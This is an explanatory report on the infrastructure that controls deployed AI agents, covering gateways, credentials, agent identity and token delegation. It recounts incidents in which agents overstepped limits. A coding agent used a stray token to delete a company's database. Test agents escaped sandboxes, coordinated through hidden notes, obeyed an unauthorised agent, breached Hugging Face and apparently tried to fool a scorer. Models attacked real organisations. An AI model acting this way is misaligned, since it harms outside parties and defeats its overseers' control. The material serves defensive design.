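# Infrastructure for deploying AI systems safely

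## What infrastructure does a deployed AI system run on?

A deployed AI system is an AI model plus the infrastructure that connects it to the world: the computers that run it, the networks that carry its messages, the accounts and keys that give it access to other services, and the logs that record what happened. Engineers designed nearly all of this infrastructure before the models existed, for people and for conventional programs that follow fixed instructions.

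Infrastructure matters more for an AI agent than for a chatbot, because a person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can act as well as answer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with both chatbots and traditional programs. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site. And while a traditional program needs its task spelled out, an agent can work from a loose instruction such as "Deal with this complaint", which leaves open what actions it will take.

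Traffic figures give only a rough idea of how many agents are at work. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. Its *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) presents this as a milestone for agents, but the figure doesn't show that agents outnumber people online, because it covers all automated traffic, including crawlers that collect text for training AI models. Those crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in data from the security firm HUMAN Security, reported by Fortune (2026). Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, but from a very small base. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same firm's report, puts agent traffic at a tiny percentage of the total in 2025.

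On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. In AI research "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the order does not limit the word to such systems, so a federal document about "SI agents" may be about ordinary customer-service bots. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies. It also reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes many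 of the technical standards in this area, has already begun to switch its wording.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can read the refunds mailbox, look up orders, request refunds and reply to customers. It can refund up to $100 per order without approval, and a member of staff decides on anything larger. The shop is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. The customers are not principals, even though the agent reads their messages.

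A customer emails the shop to say that her $38 kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and gives the order number. The email crosses the internet to the shop's mail server, which stores it before any AI is involved.

The **harness** is the ordinary software around a model that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It runs on a host, which is a computer or, more often, a rented share of one in a data centre. The shop runs its harness in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. The network around the host has an egress allowlist, a list of the only outside addresses the system may contact. The shop's list covers the mail server, the company that runs the model, and the gateway described below.

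The harness needs a credential to open the mailbox. A credential is a secret, key or token that proves to a service who is asking or what they may do. The harness gets one from the identity provider, the service that keeps a company's accounts for staff and programs and issues their credentials. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation decides what they may do. If the harness tried to open the owner's private mail, it would pass the first check but fail the second, because the shop has given it a token for the refunds mailbox alone. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give an actor only the access its present task needs.

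**The model.** The harness now combines the shop's instructions, the customer's email and a description of each tool into one long text. It sends this text to the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the shop pays for each request. The model returns more text. It has no direct connection to the mailbox or the payment company, so its output has no effect until the harness acts on it.

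When a shop uses a model to handle complaints, the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint both reach the model as text in one document. This makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Defences against it are part of deciding what an agent should be permitted to do.

The model's first output is a **tool call**, a structured request for the harness to do something. This one contains the name of the order-lookup tool and the customer's order number. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text to the model again. The record shows a $38 kettle, delivered four days ago, with no earlier refund. The model then outputs a second tool call, for the refund tool, with the order number, the amount and a reason. The loop continues until the model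 outputs a reply to the customer without another tool call.

Without a common format, a developer has to write a separate connector for every pairing of model and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in 2024, is one such format. A small program called an MCP server connects to a tool, such as the order database, and lists the tool's functions and the inputs each one takes. A client in the harness reads the list, passes the descriptions to the model and forwards the model's calls in a standard form. The shop can then change its database or its model without rewriting the code for the other. MCP defines the format of a refund request, but other components determine whether a particular refund should go through.

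A **gateway** is a checkpoint outside the agent that its traffic or tool calls must pass through. Companies have long used gateways for conventional programs, to check credentials and reject requests that are badly formed or too frequent. The shop's gateway checks that the harness has a valid token, that the order hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount doesn't exceed either the price paid or $100. The kettle refund passes these checks. Only the gateway holds the key to the payment company's service, so the key never appears in text the model reads.

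**The payment service.** The payment company's API authenticates the shop's key, finds the original charge and starts returning $38 to the customer's card. It sends a confirmation number back through the gateway and the harness to the model, which drafts a reply to the customer. The payment company can't tell from the request whether it came from a clerk, a script or an agent. A later section covers agent IDs, one proposed way to tell them apart.

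**The log.** The harness, the gateway and the payment service each keep records. The shop collects its own in a database called a log store and can match them to the payment company's records by confirmation number. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, arranged in order, form a trace. If the shop later adds a fraud-checking agent to take difficult cases from the refund agent, the records will also need to show the delegation chain, the sequence by which authority passes from a principal to an agent and on to other agents.

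### Changing the model or changing its surroundings

Suppose the shop's owner wants to be sure that the agent never refunds more than $100 by itself. She can write the rule into the model's instructions, have the model's developer train it on examples of the rule, or put a check in the gateway. Instructions and training make a larger refund less likely, while the gateway check blocks it whatever the model outputs, provided that every refund has to pass through the gateway and the check has no bugs.

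Chan and colleagues call the first kind of measure a system-level intervention, and the second agent infrastructure. They compare the first to driver training and the second to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They use "infrastructure" more narrowly than usual, to mean systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with others. This excludes what the agent needs to run, such as memory and cloud computing, so the shop's gateway counts and its host does not. They treat the software scaffolding around a model as part of the agent, so the harness does not count either. This matters because a limit inside the harness protects the shop only as long as the agent cannot alter the harness, and some agents can write and run code on the machine where their harness runs.

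The gateway cannot judge whether the complaint is valid. It can compare $38 with $100, but it cannot determine whether the lid was cracked or whether this customer has sent the same photograph to four other shops. The model or a person has to make those judgements, so the quality of the model matters however good the gateway is. Chan and colleagues describe the two kinds of measure as often complementary.

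### Attribution, interaction and response

What should the infrastructure around an agent do? Chan and colleagues give it three functions.

Attribution means tying actions, properties and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. An AI agent is not a legal entity, so if a refund goes wrong, somebody has to be able to trace it to a legally recognized person or company. Identity binding does this by authenticating a legal identity and linking it to the agent or its actions, much as number plates link cars to drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when there is a legal claim. Certification would add claims that others can check, such as which tools an agent can use or how much it may do without review. Chan and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and often did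 not check the privacy policies it vouched for. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

Interaction infrastructure shapes exchanges between an agent and everyone else. An agent channel separates agents' traffic from people's, so a payment company could suspend every agent during an attack without disconnecting human customers. An oversight layer monitors an agent's actions and lets someone step in, as when the shop's gateway passes a $250 refund to staff. Interaction infrastructure also includes protocols for communication between agents, and commitment devices such as escrow, which hold parties to their agreements.

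The third function, response, is to detect and remedy harm after it has begun. Incident reporting gathers accounts of what went wrong, including from affected agents. Rollbacks void or undo an action, as banks already do with fraudulent transactions, though some harm cannot be undone. For example, the shop may be able to cancel a refund before it settles, but it cannot reverse the disclosure if the agent has emailed one customer's home address to another.

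The shop can adopt some of this alone, such as an oversight layer or a rollback, which is useful from the first day even if no other company has one. An agent ID is useless until the services that receive it recognise it. The paper is also a research agenda, and its authors call their list of proposals incomplete. They support the proposals with reasoning and with analogies from banking, transport and the early web, but report no trial in which any of them reduced harm.

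The paper argues that training better agents is not enough, partly because nobody knows how to make a model reliably resist deliberate manipulation. Companies may therefore want further assurance before they hand an agent anything valuable. Agents from many makers will also have to deal with each other and with outside parties. A shop can choose a well-trained model for itself, but it cannot train the agents its customers send, and people can modify and run their own agents.

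The refund suggests a further reason, which seems stronger than either. The three functions supply some things that a model's behaviour cannot. Training can make a model state truthfully that it works for the shop, but any program can produce the same sentence, and the payment company cannot tell whether it is true without a credential to check. Retraining the model after a mistaken refund may prevent the next mistake, but only the payment company or the bank can bring the money back.

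The case for oversight layers is easier to challenge. If models became so reliable that the gateway's $100 check almost never stopped a bad refund, the delays and staff time might cost the shop more than the check saved. Attribution would still be useful, because even a flawless agent would have to show whom it acts for.

### Attackers and accidents

An agent could wrongly refund $3,800 because the model followed an instruction that a fraudster hid in an email, or because it dropped a decimal point. Preventing the first is security, and preventing the second is safety in the narrow sense of avoiding unintended actions. Different professions work on the two problems, but the gateway stops both refunds with the same comparison of two numbers.

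Much of the infrastructure helps with both attacks and malfunctions. Chan and colleagues want an oversight layer to reject payments when an attacker has turned an agent against its user's bank account, and to call for human help when an agent has misread its task or is stuck in a loop. They propose rollbacks for both malfunctioning and hijacked agents.

The overlap is incomplete because attackers adapt. A fraudster who discovers the $100 limit can place forty small orders and claim $95 on each. By contrast, a model that drops decimal points will keep dropping them, so the shop can find the fault by testing. A control that has caught every accident for a year may still do badly against its first determined attacker. Protective systems can also become targets. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could flood an incident-reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents, or use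 leaked records of agent IDs to pick out the agents most worth attacking.

An agent whose refund the gateway has rejected might look for another route to the same result, such as splitting the sum into smaller payments, even with no attacker involved. This resembles an accident because nobody intended it, but the agent is also probing the control much as a fraudster would. An event is a control incident when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. To prepare for one, a shop has to test its gateway against its own agent as well as against outsiders.

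## Where does existing infrastructure fall short?

The shop's gateway can stop a $3,800 refund because someone thought of that mistake and added a check for it. Most existing controls are likewise designed for the actors and mistakes that engineers anticipated. Netskope's *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) describes most organisations' security tools as built for a time when people were the only actors and processes were predictable. Netskope, which sells newer tools, overstates the case, since companies have run unattended programs for decades.

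The older designs rest on six assumptions: the actor is a person or a predictable program, one login covers a session, roles change slowly, events happen at human speed, programs do not read data as instructions, and isolating one machine contains a problem. Four incidents that companies disclosed between August 2025 and July 2026 show where these assumptions fail. Two happened in ordinary business use and two during tests of what AI models can do.

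### A person or a predictable program

Software is only part of how a shop controls its clerk. If she finds the owner's password on a note, she knows she should not use it and could lose her job if she does. A conventional refund script needs no such restraint, because it never looks for passwords and stops with an error when something is wrong. An AI agent can look for a way around the error, as a resourceful employee might, but the shop cannot count on it to share the employee's sense of what is off limits.

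On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, removed the database and the backups stored with it through a single call to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* adds that the agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

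*A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), an account on the website of the security vendor Secure.com, describes an agent that ran into a credential mismatch and then found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion.

Some details of the PocketOS incident are uncertain. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account of its actions, and models often explain their behaviour inaccurately. The Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to the live system. That would be a simpler mistake than the one in other accounts, where the agent came across the access by itself. PocketOS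 eventually recovered its data. Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, reports that Railway added a delay before deletions take effect.

### Logins and roles

When the shop's clerk signs in each morning, the mail service checks her password once and keeps her browser signed in until evening, which is reasonable because the same person is probably still at the desk. The refund agent also keeps the same credential all day, but each email it reads can change what it does next. It may be following the shop's instructions and, five minutes later, a fraudster's, while using the same credential.

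Some companies recheck their staff during a session under an approach called zero trust, which keeps verifying each user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Larry Kovalsky, a director at Netskope, argued in 2026 that these checks rely on human signals, such as a new location or an unfamiliar device. An agent redirected by a hidden instruction still runs on the same server with the same valid token, so nothing triggers another check.

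Applications often connect to each other without a person logging in. Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites sold by the software company Salesloft, connects to a business's customer records at Salesforce through OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application use another without asking for a password each time. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

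From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, attackers used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data. Kovalsky makes the stronger claim that the attackers took data from more than 700. On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) recounts that this would cancel the old tokens, but that Salesloft did not mention the theft at the time. Google found that the attack involved no flaw in Salesforce's platform, which had answered requests that carried valid credentials.

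In August 2025, human attackers used the chat agent's stolen credentials. The agent did not malfunction, and the attackers could have used a conventional calendar plug-in's credentials in the same way. The theft is good evidence against trusting a credential indefinitely on the basis of a past login, but it is weak evidence about how agents behave.

Assigning access by role creates a related problem, because an agent's access can change without triggering a review. Companies usually review a person's access when she is hired, changes jobs or leaves, or every few months. Kovalsky calls the unreviewed growth of an agent's access "authority drift" and gives three causes. An agent inherits the access of each system it connects to, developers connect it to new tools to solve immediate problems, and broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access. Suppose the shop connects its refund agent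 to the courier's tracking service in March, and in May to a shared drive so that it can read the returns policy. Both decisions are sensible, but the drive also holds supplier contracts and payroll, and nobody has approved the agent's combined access.

The PocketOS token shows this kind of gap, since it was meant for managing domains but could delete anything. Authority drift is a plausible mechanism, but Kovalsky offers no measurements of how fast agents' access grows in practice.

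### Human speed

The shop's owner might review the week's refunds every Friday. By then, a careless clerk could have approved a few dozen bad ones, which the shop would survive, but an agent with the same fault could have approved thousands. In the PocketOS case, the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, so only a check or a delay built into the deletion could have helped.

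The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages (ready-made components) through a shared service inside OpenAI's network.

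OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what followed. On 8 July agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on one of Hugging Face's production machines, which run its live service. In under 13 hours they went from that machine to administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines that engineers manage together). By 13 July they had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend, from which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

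Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected the activity to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI had weeks of warning, so speed does not fully explain the delay. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a test like the ones in July, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The section on monitoring covers why such alerts go unheeded.

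The next warning is better evidence about speed. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it within hours, removed the credential that new sandboxes would otherwise have shared, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. This was a fast repair by human standards, but agents found a different way through the rebuilt service less than two days after it came online.

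Criminals and spies can use the same speed deliberately. Kovalsky cites Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an AI coding agent against roughly 30 companies and government bodies, and that people had stepped in at only a handful of decision points.

### Data and instructions

A conventional refund program stores a customer's message without following instructions in it. Software that runs its data as commands has a bug, and attackers have exploited such bugs for decades. Hugging Face's servers had one, so when the agents uploaded a dataset in which they had placed commands, the software that processed it ran them. Engineers can fix this kind of bug because the program has no legitimate need to run those commands. But a model can't usefully handle complaints unless a customer's email influences what it does next.

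Prompt injection exploits this, but none of the four incidents began with an outsider's prompt injection, so they provide less direct evidence about this assumption than about the others. The closest parallel is how OpenAI's agents handled one another's messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

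OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving notes in the shared package service. Agents in other sandboxes found the notes and replied. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also took orders from one another. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and when METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to it. No one at OpenAI had given that agent authority over the rest. The package service stored the notes as ordinary data, but the models that read them treated many as requests to carry out. OpenAI lists the notes among the causes of the breach because they led models away from their assigned goals. This was not prompt injection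 in the usual sense, since nobody had planted the notes to deceive an agent. But agents that follow notes from senders with no authority over them might also follow a fraudster's note in a refunds mailbox.

METR had three investigators on site for six days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they say these agents were often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the agents under investigation acted as they did, on which the two reports differ. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to their tests, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could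 fool it.

### One machine at a time

The shop can unplug the clerk's laptop if a virus infects it, but unplugging the refund agent's host only stops the agent. Any token the agent has leaked or passed on still works from elsewhere. Within days of the first warnings about the Drift theft, Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported that the thieves had also gone after tokens for Drift's connections to services other than Salesforce. A company that had cut only the Salesforce connection was still exposed. Google advised customers to treat tokens for the other connections as compromised too.

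OpenAI's sandboxes had a similar weakness. They were separate, but many used the same package service and, until early July, the same credential. METR explains that the service does not hide one user's activity from another. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service.

Ending the runs did not solve the problem either. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. During the clean-up, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

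Anthropic disclosed a simpler sandbox fault. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

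In four of the runs, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It had noted in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them in late July.

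### How common are these problems?

Surveys give a wider view than four incidents, but a less reliable one. The most quoted is from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit computer security group. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* reports that 82% of organisations have unknown AI agents running in their systems and that 65% had an incident involving an agent in the past year. The announcement also lists data exposure (61%), disrupted operations (43%) and financial losses (35%), but does not make clear whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those that had an incident.

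The survey ran online in January 2026 and drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, paid for it and helped write the questions, while the Cloud Security Alliance did the analysis. People who had experienced problems with agents may well have been more likely to respond. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that 82% had discovered agents they did not know about, a weaker claim than its headline makes. An organisation that discovers an unknown agent had a gap in its records, but it also had some means of finding the agent. The article also reports that 68% of respondents said they had strong visibility into their agents, which may be the more useful result. At least half of the sample must therefore have claimed strong visibility and also discovered unknown agents.

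In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published a second survey, commissioned by the security company Zenity, in which 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. That is 18 points below the 65% in the first survey. Even if the first survey's 418 respondents had been a random sample, chance would account for an error of only about five points either way. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain more of the gap than chance does. Neither figure is a dependable estimate of how often agents cause trouble across the economy, but both surveys show that many security staff believe they have already had an incident.

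A May 2026 survey of the US government has similar limits. The research firm Market Connections and the publisher GovExec questioned 275 IT and security leaders in civilian and defence agencies. According to Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice*, 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero-trust systems, 24% had real visibility into what AI does through APIs, and 13% enforced security policy consistently across agents, applications and devices. Kovalsky adds that 78% agreed that agents should be managed inside a zero-trust system, not as exceptions to it.

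Netskope, Kovalsky's employer, sponsored the survey, and GovExec's *Zero Trust at the Crossroads* advertised an event at which Netskope's staff would discuss the results. Kovalsky writes "11 percent of agencies", but the percentages are shares of the 275 people who answered about their own agencies, and many of them may work for the same large department. The low figure for visibility is still hard to dismiss, since officials have little reason to make their own agencies look worse than they are.

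### Were these ordinary misconfigurations?

A sceptic could accept everything above and still argue that agents may need no new infrastructure, only competent use of what already exists. Companies left powerful keys unsecured, did not check that a network was closed, and ignored alarms. Security staff have warned against all of these mistakes for years. The table lists each incident with an ordinary measure that might have prevented it.

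| Incident | Dates | Scale | Layer that failed | Ordinary measure that might have helped | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Drift tokens | 8–18 August 2025 | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | Standing credentials between applications | Narrower tokens that expire sooner | The Hacker News |
| PocketOS deletion | 24 April 2026 | One company's live database and backups, later recovered | Limits on what a token could do | A token valid only for domains; backups kept elsewhere | Crane |
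| Hugging Face breach | 8–13 July 2026 | 41 production machines; about 700 agents | A package service that sandboxes shared | Separate credentials; stopping the tests after the June alert | OpenAI and METR |
| Anthropic's test runs | From April 2026, disclosed 30 July | Three organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs | Network isolation that was never in place | Testing for internet access before each run | Anthropic |

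In three of the four cases, the sceptic is largely right about how the damage became possible. Anthropic says that its models got in by basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and calls the episode closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a model failure. Even the Hugging Face breach depended partly on carelessness, because users had left credentials in public. The agents also exploited the cloud service of another company, Modal, whose technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left a way in that required no login (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever. David Soto, the security chief of Trellix, gives much the same advice in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*.

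Some of these verdicts come from interested parties. An AI developer has reason to blame a network setting rather than its model, and a security vendor has reason to say that old tools no longer work. The sceptic's case is also weaker for Hugging Face than for the rest. The agents used flaws in the package service that its maker didn't know about, so OpenAI had no update to install. The repair of 5 and 6 July was in line with good practice, but it held for less than two days. Stopping the tests in June would probably have prevented the breach, but someone would have had to recognise what the alert meant.

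One way to test the sceptic's reading is to imagine the same misconfigurations with a conventional program in place of the agent. The Drift theft would still have happened, because people carried it out. The other three incidents would not. A script in place of PocketOS's agent would have stopped at the wrong credential, and a conventional test program with an accidental internet connection would have left it unused. In these cases the misconfiguration made the harm possible, but the harm happened because the agent looked for another way to finish its task. A company whose small lapses have gone unexploited for years, because nothing inside its network was searching for them, can't expect that to continue with agents. OpenAI warns that groups of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect setup.

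It is less clear how much of this applies to a refund agent. OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to break into systems and had switched off protections customers normally have. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and harness of its public products. It ran these experiments itself after the breach and calls them preliminary. PocketOS is the only one of the four cases in which an ordinary commercial agent did the damage during routine work.

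Still, a model can start testing its limits without being ordered to attack anything. In May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried to break through the package service to get them, but failed. In the July tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The PocketOS agent had also hit an obstacle, and the shop's agent will hit obstacles every week, such as an order number that does not exist or a refund that the gateway rejects.

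The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that two disclosures from AI developers in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. But one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The law firm's caution is sound, but there have probably been more incidents than are known, since two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing.

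Existing good practice should probably come first, because it would have prevented or reduced most of this harm at little cost. But some problems have no established practice to follow. For example, no standard setting makes a model ignore instructions in the text it has to read. And when Hugging Face went to the police in July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI did not announce that the agent's models were its own until five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

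## How can a service tell which agent is acting, and for whom?

When an agent signs in with its owner's password, the service can't distinguish it from the owner. Suppose the owner of the online shop had given the refund agent her own mail login. The mail service would log every message under her name, including those the agent wrote. If one of them emailed a customer's address to a stranger, the log would not show which of them did it. The agent could also open everything she can, and she could lock it out only by changing her own password.

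Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo work on digital identity at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), they report that people now commonly share logins with agents this way. Finance and health care depend on non-repudiation, meaning evidence good enough that a person cannot credibly deny an action, and sharing logins undermines it. An agent that runs on someone's laptop under that person's user account causes the same problem.

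Shared API keys are little better, since anyone who holds a key can use it and the key doesn't identify who did. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

South, Marro and colleagues say in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has granted it the permissions it is using.

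### A name for the running program

"The refund agent" can mean the model, which thousands of other companies also use. It can also mean the shop's configuration of that model, with its instructions and tools, or the one copy running on a particular host at 10:14 this morning. The most mature technology identifies the running copy, which engineers call a workload.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used framework for this. The shop first registers a name for the refund agent, along with properties that any genuine copy will have, such as the system account it runs under and a digital fingerprint of its software. When a copy starts, a small program on the same host checks it against the registered properties. If it matches, it receives a short-lived certificate, which it can use to open an encrypted connection to the gateway in which both ends prove who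 they are.

Nobody has to paste a password into a file where another agent might find it, as the PocketOS agent found its token. A rogue program on the same host can't obtain the refund agent's certificate just by requesting it, because its own properties don't match. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs such a system in production.

The certificate covers only the two ends of one connection. When the gateway calls the payment company, the company sees the gateway and not the agent behind it. The certificate also doesn't identify the person the agent works for.

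### A token with two names

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screen where a user decides whether an app may see their calendar. After the user signs in with an identity provider and approves limited access, the provider gives the app a token like the ones Drift used. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with a second token that identifies the user.

If the agent simply reuses the owner's token, it again looks exactly like her. Token exchange avoids this. The agent sends the identity provider both the owner's token and its own credential, and the identity provider checks them and issues a new token that names the owner and the agent in separate fields. For the refund agent, the new token might look like this:

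| Field | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The shop's identity provider | Shows who signed the token |
| `sub` (subject) | The shop owner's account | Names the person the agent acts for |
| `act` (actor) | Refund agent, copy 27 | Names the agent using the token |
| `aud` (audience) | The refund gateway | Stops other services from accepting it |
| `scope` | Request refunds | States the general permission |
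| `authorization_details` | Order 20817, at most $100 | Narrows the permission to one job |
| `iat` and `exp` | 10:14 and 10:19 | Give the times of issue and expiry |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of copy 27's public key | Ties the token to one key holder |

The customer who complained about the kettle appears in neither `sub` nor `act`, because she has given the agent no authority. The gateway checks the identity provider's signature, which is invalid if any field has been changed. It then checks that the token is intended for the gateway, has not expired and covers this refund.

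The last field protects against theft. Most tokens today are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, including the thieves who took the Drift tokens. Under a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent also signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint in the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't use it. Someone who controls the agent's host may be able to use the key as well, so DPoP protects less against a deep intrusion than against the theft of a token left in a log. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

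South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect with a delegation credential. It holds the agent's identity and properties, the permissions the user has delegated, information about the user, and signatures for verifying all of this. To show why the agent's properties matter, they describe a doctor's agent that can read text but cannot process video. It logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use the whole record. The agent then makes a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review.

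*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes similar fields for agent identity, delegation chains and attestation. It is one author's proposal, although it is titled a standard extension.

OAuth is also designed for users who are present to give consent, but the refund agent may need approval long after the owner has gone home. An existing extension sends the request to her phone and issues the token once she approves. This works for an occasional large refund, but she could not answer a prompt for every action a busy agent takes.

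### When one agent calls another

Suppose the shop adds its fraud-checking agent, and the refund agent passes it a doubtful claim. The identity provider can issue another token in which `sub` is still the owner, `act` is now the fraud checker, and a second `act` inside the first records the refund agent. The new token should carry less authority than the old one, because the fraud checker needs to read order histories but not to send money.

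This works within the shop, where one identity provider issues every token. It is harder when the fraud checker asks a courier's agent whether the parcel arrived. The courier has no prior reason to trust the shop's identity provider. Its systems may also use different words for permissions, so a program cannot tell whether "shipment history" is narrower or wider than "read orders". Under the standard that defines the `act` field, the earlier agents' names are only informational, and a service should consider only the current agent when making its decision.

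Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no deployed protocol can prove who authorised which agent to take an action three or four steps down a chain. Engineers have submitted a draft design combining SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. When the review appeared in April 2026, the draft's security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

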